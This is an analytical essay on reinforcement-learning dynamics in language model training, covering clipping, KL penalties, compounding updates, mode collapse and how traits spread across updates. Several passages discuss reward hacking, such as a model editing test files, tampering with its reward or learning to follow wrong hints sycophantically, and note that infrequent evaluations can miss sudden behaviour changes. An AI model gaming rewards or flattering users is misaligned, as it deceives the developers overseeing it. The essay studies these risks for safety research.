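Staleness can make an update slower, noisier or biased, depending mostly on the correction used. Full-sequence ratios keep the update correct on average but add noise, which slows learning. Clipping and masking slow learning by removing the gradient from particular tokens or responses. Per-token ratios reduce the noise but leave a bias. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, the methods with more bias and less noise learned faster at first and then collapsed.

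Li and Liu argue that the bias of per-token ratios is tolerable when staleness comes only from gradient steps, because clipping and similar controls can keep that staleness small, but not when the differences are large and have several causes, such as different experts and different engines. This may settle a disagreement about whether training needs the ratio at all. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* both attribute stability to limits on the size of the update rather than to the ratio's correction. Zheng and colleagues' run without the ratio collapsed quickly, but their engines differed far more than usual.

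A bias may not show up in the final score. Zheng and colleagues found that all their stable runs reached similar peak accuracy, whether they took one gradient step per batch or several. But accuracy on competition mathematics is a poor measure of the habits a model picked up in training, so two runs that discarded different samples could reach the same score with different habits.

The bias can also reverse the direction of learning. The VeXact paper reports an experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic with vLLM for ten steps, using the inference engine's recorded probabilities. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability moved against the advantage, so rewarded tokens became less likely or penalised tokens more likely. With VeXact, every token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage. The paper's explanation is that training improves the probabilities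 that the training engine computes, but these improvements don't fully carry over to the engine that writes the text.

KL divergence, the usual measure of how far an update moves the policy, can fail to reveal these problems. In the GRPO run with recomputed denominators, KL estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40. The estimates stayed close because they compared the training engine only with itself.

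## Do many small updates add up to gradual change?

Even if every update is as small as the developer intends, many updates can add up to a large change, because PPO measures each one from the policy that the previous update produced. A token that has just reached a ratio of 1.2 starts the next update at 1, so the clip range doesn't limit the total change in its probability over many updates.

If a token's ratio reached 1.2 in every update, its probability would rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 47 updates. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had about 650 updates. If the ratio instead reached the lower limit of 0.8 each time, a token's probability would fall from 0.99 to below 0.01 in 21 updates.

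A KL limit also resets with each update, and the total KL can exceed the sum of the KLs from the individual updates. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten updates in the same direction with a KL of 0.001 each leave the policy at a KL of about 0.1 from where it began, which is ten times their sum.

### Steady change that looks sudden

Whether a change seems gradual depends on the scale. A natural scale for training is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a behaviour happens and the probability that it doesn't. If a behaviour depends on one token, raising that token's logit by 0.2 raises the log-odds by 0.2, whatever the starting probability. But users and evaluators see how often the behaviour happens. The table follows a behaviour that starts at one in a million and gains 0.2 in log-odds per update. The last column uses the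 DeepSeek-R1-Zero batch size.

| Updates | Log-odds | Frequency | Expected cases in 8,192 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.008 |
| 20 | −9.8 | 0.005% | 0.4 |
| 46 | −4.6 | 1% | 80 |
| 58 | −2.2 | 10% | 800 |
| 69 | 0 | 50% | 4,100 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 90% | 7,400 |

The behaviour stays below 10% for the first 46 updates, then rises from 10% to 90% over the next 22. A developer who evaluated the model every 100 updates could find the behaviour almost absent in one evaluation and dominant in the next. Tracking the probability of a particular bad response, instead of counting how often it appears, would reveal the increase from the start, but the developer would have to know which response to track.

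The early part of this climb is also the least realistic. When the behaviour has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 8,192 responses has less than a 1% chance of containing it, and a behaviour that never appears in a rollout gets no direct push. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy policy with a separate parameter for each action, where a trait that no action displays cannot change in frequency, even if it is linked to reward. In a language model, pushes on related responses could still make the behaviour more likely through shared parameters.

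How quickly a behaviour could become more likely also depends on which limit applies. These figures assume that the behaviour depends on one decision and that its probability moves as far as the limit allows in every update.

| Change in frequency | Ratio of 1.2 per update | KL of 0.01 per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 1% | 51 updates | about 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 10% to 90% | 13 | about 13 |

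A KL limit and a ratio clip allow about the same speed of change once a behaviour is common, but a KL limit allows a very rare behaviour to reach 1% probability almost at once. The ratio clip therefore restricts new behaviour more tightly, at least when it actually keeps the ratio within the clipping range.

### Why the same reward keeps pushing

A limit that compounds over many updates would matter less if training stopped reinforcing a behaviour once it had rewarded it enough. In 2023, two AI alignment researchers argued that PPO has no such stopping point and can produce unlimited updates from a single kind of reward.

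In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. Both start at 50%. The value estimate starts at 0 and moves to the latest reward after each sample, while the update adds each advantage to the sampled word's logit. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, so its probability rises to 73%, and the value estimate moves to 1. If "party" comes next, its advantage is −0.5 and the value estimate falls to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5. Each such pair of samples widens the gap between the two logits by 1. The model eventually stops producing "party", even though its reward is half that of "wedding".

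Their fix subtracts the estimated value of the action the model took from the reward, instead of the average value of the situation. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches 1, another "wedding" has an advantage of 0. Over training, each word's logit rises by its reward and then stops, which leaves "wedding" at about 62%. The total increase still depends on the scale of the rewards. In another of their examples, an agent earns 10 for eating pizza and 100 for tampering with its own reward. The resulting logit gap of 90 is finite, but it makes tampering almost certain.

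They tested the fix on a tiny language model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which alternates between cooperating and defecting. The modified algorithm did not settle on a single strategy, but its results varied across ten runs, and it may have been drifting slowly towards choosing at random. If it generally drifts towards random choice, it avoids the problem only because it fails to learn.

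Critics replied that the value estimate oscillates because the learning rate is fixed, which is a well-known problem, and that an exact advantage does not oscillate. They blamed the loss of variety on insufficient exploration. They added that losing all variety is sometimes desirable, because a warehouse robot should never choose to injure a worker.

The critics are right about the oscillation, but removing it wouldn't make the policy stop short of always choosing "wedding". With an exact value estimate, the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5 times the current probability of "party", so it shrinks as "party" becomes rarer and reaches zero only when "party" is gone. Expected reward is highest when the policy always picks the best option, however small that option's lead.

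Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this without value estimates or sampling noise. Their policy chooses among outcomes, each with its own logit, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a,

rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

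Under the natural policy gradient, which cancels the probabilities in the formula, the log-ratio grows at a constant rate equal to the difference in reward, much like the steady climb in the first table. This is the linear change described in the paper's abstract. The theorem, however, covers the ordinary gradient, where how strongly an update pushes an outcome also depends on how common that outcome already is.

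Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 30% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If a solution earns 1 and a failure 0, both methods have an advantage of 0.6. The push on A's logit is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the push on B's is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so A becomes even more likely relative to B, although both methods work equally well. The natural gradient would push both logits by 0.6 and keep A three times as likely as B.

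Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable even with equal rewards, but their formula supports a weaker conclusion. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't drift on average. In the example, the policy drifts only because some attempts fail, and the drift slows as failures become rare.

Under the same formula, a better but rarer strategy emerges even more suddenly than in the first table. With only two strategies, the climb from 0.1% to 1% takes about 34 times as long as the climb from 10% to 90%. If the log-odds rose at a constant rate, the first climb would take only about half as long as the second. Language models share parameters between responses and usually train with Adam, so neither calculation should match them closely.

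### Head starts and better strategies

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied in 2026 how the starting frequencies of competing strategies determine which one prevails. In its toy policy, two of the three actions earn the same high reward. Geodesic proves that when training follows the exact gradient, whichever of the two starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead. With sampled rollouts, two actions that start out equally likely can also separate, because the one sampled more often by chance in the first batches gets more reinforcement. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduce this effect of chance.

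Small updates therefore make the outcome more predictable, but they don't remove the advantage of a head start. They follow the path of the exact gradient more slowly and with less noise than large updates do.

In another version, the rewards are unequal. A faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while a hack that always works earns 1. Suppose the model starts with faithful attempts 30% of the time, hacks 10% and failures 60%. The faithful strategy has a push of 0.3 × 0.46, or about 0.14, against 0.07 for the hack, so it grows faster at first. Once failures are rare, faithful attempts earn slightly less than average and the hack replaces them. With exact gradients, this model always ends with the hack if training runs long enough, but an evaluation halfway through could find a faithful model that is still improving.

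In Geodesic's last example, which concerns motives, two ways of thinking lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Both earn the same reward in training, so their starting proportions decide which one dominates. Runs with different starting proportions have identical training curves but behave differently in new situations. Geodesic cautions that none of this proves that language models behave the same way.

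In *Physics of RL*, a rare strategy can overtake a common one if it earns more reward from the start, if it improves faster with practice, or if what the model learns about it in one training environment carries over to others. On a log-log plot, the number of environments needed to make up for a low starting probability follows a nearly straight line against that probability. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as probably unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to improve the strategy of thinking about reward.

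Testing such models requires measuring what makes a trait spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down a trait's rise into the training pressures behind it. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines.

### Evidence from language models

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied which habits training amplifies. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, in which each set of worked solutions had a recognisable format, such as a particular style of code or plain language. They then trained the models with PPO on school arithmetic and tracked the formats of their answers. In almost every mixture, the model converged on one format. In the main example, a 150-million-parameter model did so within the first pass over the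 training problems, when its accuracy also rose most. Later in training, the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly.

The starting frequencies of the formats were not enough to predict which one would win. One model started with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second almost exclusively. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of pretraining data in the first format. The new model started with a similar mix, but the first format won, even though the second was still more accurate at the start. Final accuracy was lower than in the first run.

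Most of the models favoured the format that was most accurate before training, which fits a reward advantage better than an advantage from being common at the start. A larger model with 1 billion parameters moved to plain language, initially its least common format. But reward doesn't explain every change. One small model, pretrained on a single format, at first mixed two styles of quotation marks in its code and then settled on one, although the reward depended only on the answer.

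Head starts have a clearer effect in a grid task by Sinha and colleagues. Two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 routes lead to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training, but by the end nearly all its runs went to the one with more routes, despite an entropy bonus.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If one answer appears 12 times in 16 responses and another appears twice, the rarer answer's reward counts six times as much. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with three kinds of reasoning problem that have several valid answers. Ordinary GRPO found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers, while the modified version found 44%, 90% and 61%.

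The modified objective can preserve variety and still make bad behaviour more common, because in theory it leads to probabilities proportional to reward. For example, the coding model fixes the bug 60% of the time and edits the test file 5% of the time. If the program counted these as separate outcomes and both earned a reward of 1, training would move them towards 50% each.

Concentration may also end in sudden failure. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties. Accuracy rose under all five methods, then dropped abruptly late in training, even though each method limits individual updates in some way.

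To explain this, they group responses that training reinforces or suppresses together and call each group a strategy. In one test, these groups matched recognisable solution methods. They prove that, as long as accuracy stays above zero, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will with high probability concentrate almost all the probability of responses to a prompt on one strategy. The proof assumes that each gradient step starts from a fresh behaviour policy, so the limits reset at every step.

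They also argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate, so concentration on fewer strategies must eventually cause a collapse. This argument is less convincing, because a model that solved every problem with a single method would not seem to lose accuracy. Mismatch between inference and training engines can cause similar late collapses, so the fall in accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause.

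Two other findings support their explanation. They compared the gradients of different responses to the same prompt with an index that is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and rises as they become more alike. The index crossed a warning threshold early in GRPO training, well before accuracy fell. They also had an offline model suggest different strategies for each problem, and added a term that pushes training to strengthen several strategies equally. Together, these changes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 43.3% to 56.7%. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing term seems to matter.

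### A penalty on distance from the starting model

A clip or a per-update KL limit moves along with the policy. Developers can also add a penalty that stays in place, by choosing a fixed reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning, and training for

expected reward − β × KL(current policy, reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Here KL is the average of ln(current probability / reference probability) over the current policy's own responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list its purposes as preventing language drift, excessive optimisation of the reward and forgetting. The penalty doesn't reset, so it can limit the total distance.

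The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives for a choice among a finite number of actions:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)

Every action with nonzero probability under the reference model therefore keeps some probability. The log-odds between two actions shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β and then stop. Ordinary PPO lacks this stopping point, which can still be very far from where training started. The table assumes that one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0.

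| β | Shift in log-odds | Behaviour starting at one in a million | Behaviour starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 is enough to take a one-in-a-million behaviour from rare to nearly universal. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed penalty can't prevent the policy from concentrating on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

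The penalty works better for habits that don't affect reward. If two behaviours get the same reward, the formula keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference model, so the penalty opposes both the head-start effect and the drift that clipping causes. But it also preserves any existing imbalance. With a very small β, the coding model would still fix the bug 12 times as often as it edits the test file, or 92% against 8% once failures have disappeared. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the objective itself tends to put most of the probability on one high-reward region, and proposes rescaling the rewards instead of relying on the penalty.

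Because of the penalty, a policy can do at least as well as the reference model on the combined objective only if its KL is no greater than its gain in reward divided by β. With a gain of 0.3 and a β of 0.05, the limit is 6 nats for a whole response. A behaviour could go from one in a million to 40% within that limit, since the change requires a KL of less than 5 nats.

The KL penalty can be much smaller for losing a behaviour than for gaining one. Suppose the reference model admits failure in 5% of its reports. A policy that never admits it, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of about 0.05. With β at 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.003 in reward. The penalty is about 0.69 for a policy that does in every response something the reference model does in one response in a million. The penalty is therefore better at preventing new behaviours than at preserving rare good ones.

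Results depend on the strength of the penalty and how the program computes it. When Zhao and colleagues increased the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept some plain-language answers instead of switching entirely to code. It reached about the same accuracy, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts stayed stable. Performance with no penalty was similar to performance with a coefficient of 0.001.

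Shah and colleagues found that several common implementations don't correctly apply the penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. One adds ln(current probability / reference probability) directly to the training loss. The gradient of that term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, because probabilities always add up to 1. The term therefore adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model on average. In experiments with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it made training unstable at several settings.

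The version of the KL penalty that GRPO made popular pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but it leaves out part of the correct gradient. It adjusts the choice of each token without discouraging the policy from steering towards texts where it differs more from the reference model. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward instead gives the correct gradient on average when the samples are fresh. Shah and colleagues found that this second version trained stably on mathematics and produced models that did better on mathematics and on college-level science questions not used in training.

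## Does a limit on output probabilities limit change in other situations?

A training program usually measures ratios and KL only on its training prompts, but the parameters it changes also affect the model's behaviour on every other prompt. How much training on programming problems changes the model's medical advice depends on how the network connects the two tasks.

### Where a KL limit does bound behaviour

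A limit on KL does restrict behaviour on the prompts where someone measures it. Suppose a grader scores every response between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the response admits a failure and 0 if it doesn't. *TMS* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can change the average score on a set of prompts by at most

average over those prompts of √(2 × KL)

where KL compares the whole responses that the two models give to each prompt. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality. A tighter bound of √(KL/2) also holds, because the average of a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the TV. If KL is 0.02 for whole responses, the share that admit a failure can change by at most 10 percentage points.

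A total KL of 0.02 over a 1,000-token response averages 0.00002 per token, 1/500 of the 0.01 limit in the TRPO experiments. At 0.01 per token, the total would be 10 and the bound on the change in probability would exceed 1, so it would not limit the change.

The bound also doesn't cover prompts outside the set. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks a model learned earlier, using the KL on those tasks. According to the paper, the usual KL penalty in GRPO covers only the current task's prompts, so it protects earlier abilities only if the old and new prompts are similar enough. Measuring KL on the old prompts would solve this, but the paper describes doing so as impractical in large training runs because of the computation required and data privacy.

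### How a gradient step reaches other situations

Take an action a that the policy sampled in a training situation s, and any action b in a different situation x. After a small gradient step on the first,

change in ln π(b | x) ≈ step size × weight × [gradient of ln π(a | s) · gradient of ln π(b | x)]

The dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when the parameter changes that make a more likely also make b more likely. The clip affects only the weight, which depends on the ratio of a in s, and PPO does not limit the inner product. If b's probability is more sensitive to the shared parameters than a's, the policy can change more in the untrained situation than in the trained one.

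If a policy had separate parameters for every situation, the inner product between different situations would be zero. The representation collapse that Moalla and colleagues studied is close to the opposite extreme.

Researchers have measured these side effects mostly in value-based methods, which estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained such agents on Atari games and found that a single gradient step on 32 samples changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many steps a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

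They attribute churn to noisy updates to a network whose parameters affect every state. When they froze all but the last layer, churn dropped sharply. Making the training data or targets stationary had little effect.

Churn of this kind overstates how much a PPO policy would change. When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a tiny change in those values can make a value-based agent switch completely from one action to the other, whereas a PPO policy's probabilities would move only slightly. Much of the churn was also harmless. Late in training on a small ball-catching game, it was concentrated in positions where the choice of action no longer mattered. However, in a preliminary test in the appendix to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, an agent that outputs probabilities, as PPO's does, had a policy change comparable to that of the other Atari agents. This change shrank to zero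 as the learning rate did.

The best evidence on PPO itself comes from Tang and Berseth's *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024). They argue that a policy can stay within the clip range in the current minibatch but move outside it, unnoticed, in other states, including those from earlier minibatches.

One study found clear churn in PPO on simulated robot tasks, meaning that updates changed the policy's output in states outside the training batch. To reduce churn, the study drew a second batch at every step and penalised the policy for changing its output on that batch. The penalty lowered churn throughout training and raised reward on most tasks. With networks four times as wide, average reward on the Ant task rose from 3,014 to 4,917.

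So PPO changes behaviour outside the minibatch, and these changes are large enough to affect learning. But the second batch came from the same task as the first, so the experiment can't show how training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another.

### The Price equation

Developers usually care less about individual probabilities than about how often a model shows some trait, such as flattery. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives an exact formula for how one update changes a trait's average level.

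Let s be a response's trait score, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the response's full-sequence ratio. Weighting the old policy's responses by ω, as in importance sampling, gives

new trait level = average of ω × (new score) = average of (ω × s) + average of (ω × change in s)

with both averages taken over the old policy's responses. Now subtract the old trait level, which is the average of s. Because ω averages exactly 1, the average of ω × s minus the average of s is the covariance of ω and s, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. This gives

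change in trait level = covariance(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The biologist George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Its first term is called selection and its second transmission. A response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero for traits that a grader can judge from the text alone.

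The equation shows how a trait can spread even if it does not affect the reward. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and sounds confident in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An update makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely.

| Answer | Old share | Ratio | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
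| Correct, hesitant | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, confident | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, hesitant | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 52%, which matches the covariance of 0.02. The paper calls this hitchhiking. If confidence were equally common in correct and wrong answers, the same ratios would leave the share at 50%.

The equation also shows when a limit on ratios limits a trait. If every whole response's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, a trait present in 1% of responses could reach at most 1.2% in one update. For this bound to hold, the limit must apply to whole responses to the prompts where the developer wants to know the trait's level, but PPO's clip acts on single tokens in responses to the training prompts.

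### Learning to follow wrong hints

To test the equation on a language model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 500 million parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in a control run, a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Separate runs used hints that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Every run lasted 100 updates, and each update used 16 questions with eight responses per question.

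They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions, each in two versions whose hints suggested different wrong answers. The score is how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained on hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, and in the control, the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The sum of the covariances over all 100 updates predicted the total change to within 0.033 on average.

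"Hitchhiking" may be the wrong word for this result, because sycophancy itself raised reward in training, unlike confidence in the table, which only accompanied higher reward. With four options, guessing is correct 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is correct half the time doubles a guesser's reward. The evaluation questions were the same kind of arithmetic with reworded hints, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would also defer to a user about medicine or politics.

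It does show that an ordinary reward for correctness can make a model follow nearly every wrong hint within 100 updates. The training program didn't use clipping, but clipping would have changed nothing because the program took only one gradient step per batch.

### Changes inside the model

The second experiment tracked traits inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school arithmetic for 20 updates. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They chose five features that were most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong ones and five with almost no link to correctness. In the first version, they trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a given response always had the same scores and the transmission term was zero.

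The features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active. The covariance predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98. The features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers in training continued to rise. Judging by the reward curve, a developer would have expected the internal change to last much longer.

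The paper also reports how unevenly each update reweighted the model's responses, and its figures imply that the standard deviation of the whole-response ratios was between about 0.24 and 0.62. This limits how far any trait with a fixed score could have moved, because the change in its average score is the covariance between the score and the ratio, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. A trait in 1% of responses could have reached at most about 3% in the mildest of these updates and 7% in the strongest, and it would have approached those limits only if the update favoured almost exactly the responses that had it.

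In the second version, the researchers trained all layers, so the same text could produce different internal activity after an update. The average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for the five features linked to correct answers, compared with 2% for the five linked to wrong answers. For one feature, selection raised the average activity by about 0.10 over the first three updates, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Measurements on fresh samples confirmed the direction of both effects in all three runs.

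Importance ratios can't reveal transmission, because they only compare a text's probability under the two policies. If an update changes a model's internal reasons for an answer but not the answer's probability, the ratio is 1. That change could matter in a new situation where the old and new reasons lead to different behaviour. But the researchers didn't try to interpret the features they tracked, so it isn't clear that any of those features corresponds to a disposition.

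### How trained tendencies carry over

Brown and Young (2026) studied behaviour in new situations directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

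The training didn't determine these choices, but they were consistent. Scores for each object, calculated separately for each agent from three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents usually preferred objects with the same shape as their training goal over objects with the same colour. Training on a second object didn't erase the preferences from the first. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value that feature more and the second object's new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences.

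Brown and Young can predict much of this with a simple model, in which training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to how similar their representations in the network are. This similarity is the same kind of inner product that determines how a gradient step affects other situations. The model has only 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents in the full study. When fitted only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. The agents were small image-processing networks, and the researchers trained only one copy of each, so it is unclear how far these patterns apply to language models.

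At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a large language model in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built separately, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on three.

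In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The training conversations contained no such tasks, so limiting the ratios in those conversations could not have directly controlled this change.

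The researchers also kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This did not significantly improve results on any of 10 evaluations, whereas rewarding beneficial behaviour significantly improved seven. The behaviour they rewarded therefore mattered more than the situations the model saw.

The change outside the training domain can be as large as the change inside it. In another test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had not had any reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 0.46 on a set of general alignment questions, though the scales differ, so the comparison is rough. A model that had gone through the beneficial training lost 0.31 on HealthBench and 0.07 on the alignment questions. This suggests that reinforcement learning can entrench a disposition.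 However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect as the beneficial training.

These experiments show how widely a change can spread, but not how quickly it spreads. The OpenAI model may have improved a little with every update. The researchers plotted many of its scores against the share of training completed, so those plots don't show how far the policy moved between measurements.

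### The case for gradual change

The best argument that small output changes mean small changes elsewhere comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the model's scores on the other benchmarks barely fell after GRPO and fell much more after supervised fine-tuning.

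"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" found that the KL between the original and final models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it mostly reweights answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model towards answers it would never have produced.

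If the relationship between KL and forgetting also held for dispositions, a developer could estimate change in all situations from the KL on training prompts. The relationship is evidence that change is gradual, and the inner-product formula helps explain it, since a smaller step changes the policy less in every situation. But its strength and direction vary between studies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so KL explained about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on another, a larger KL often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each of its correlations uses only six data points.

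A more basic problem with extending the result to dispositions is that forgetting benchmarks mostly measure what a model can still do, whereas a disposition is what it tends to do. The OpenAI model's tendency to hack its reward changed a lot, but its ability to follow instructions did not suffer. Most of Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks would probably have missed such a change. They also measured KL over an entire training run, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how much change a single update can cause.

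A second argument is that developers can save checkpoints during training and inspect them. This works if the trait changes slowly enough and the developer knows what to test. In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers measured the model every five updates, which let them follow its growing deference to wrong hints. In the internal-feature experiment, the same schedule would have missed most of the change while it was happening. Later inspection would still show where the features ended up, so the main loss from infrequent checkpoints is the chance to stop early. Not knowing what to test is a bigger problem, because someone who trained a model on health conversations would have no obvious reason to test it for cheating on code.

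### What no one has measured

No one seems to have measured how much a disposition changes in each PPO update and compared it with that update's ratios or KL on the training batch. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL, but they measure behavior change only over a whole run and only through benchmark scores. Tang and Berseth measure change over single steps, but in robot control and within one task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* comes closest, since it measures both ratios and traits for each update. But it measures the ratios on the evaluation prompts, uses no clipping and never reuses a batch, so it can't show whether a tighter clip range would have slowed the change in the trait.

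The missing experiment would train one model several times with different clip ranges and numbers of gradient steps, and measure a set of traits after each update on prompts unrelated to the training task. A developer who counted how often a trait appears would need about 40,000 responses from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% at the 5% significance level. With the Price equation, they could reuse one set of responses and measure only how the update changed their probabilities. If the update made every response with the trait 1.2 times as likely and left the rest almost unchanged, about 800 responses from the old version would be enough.
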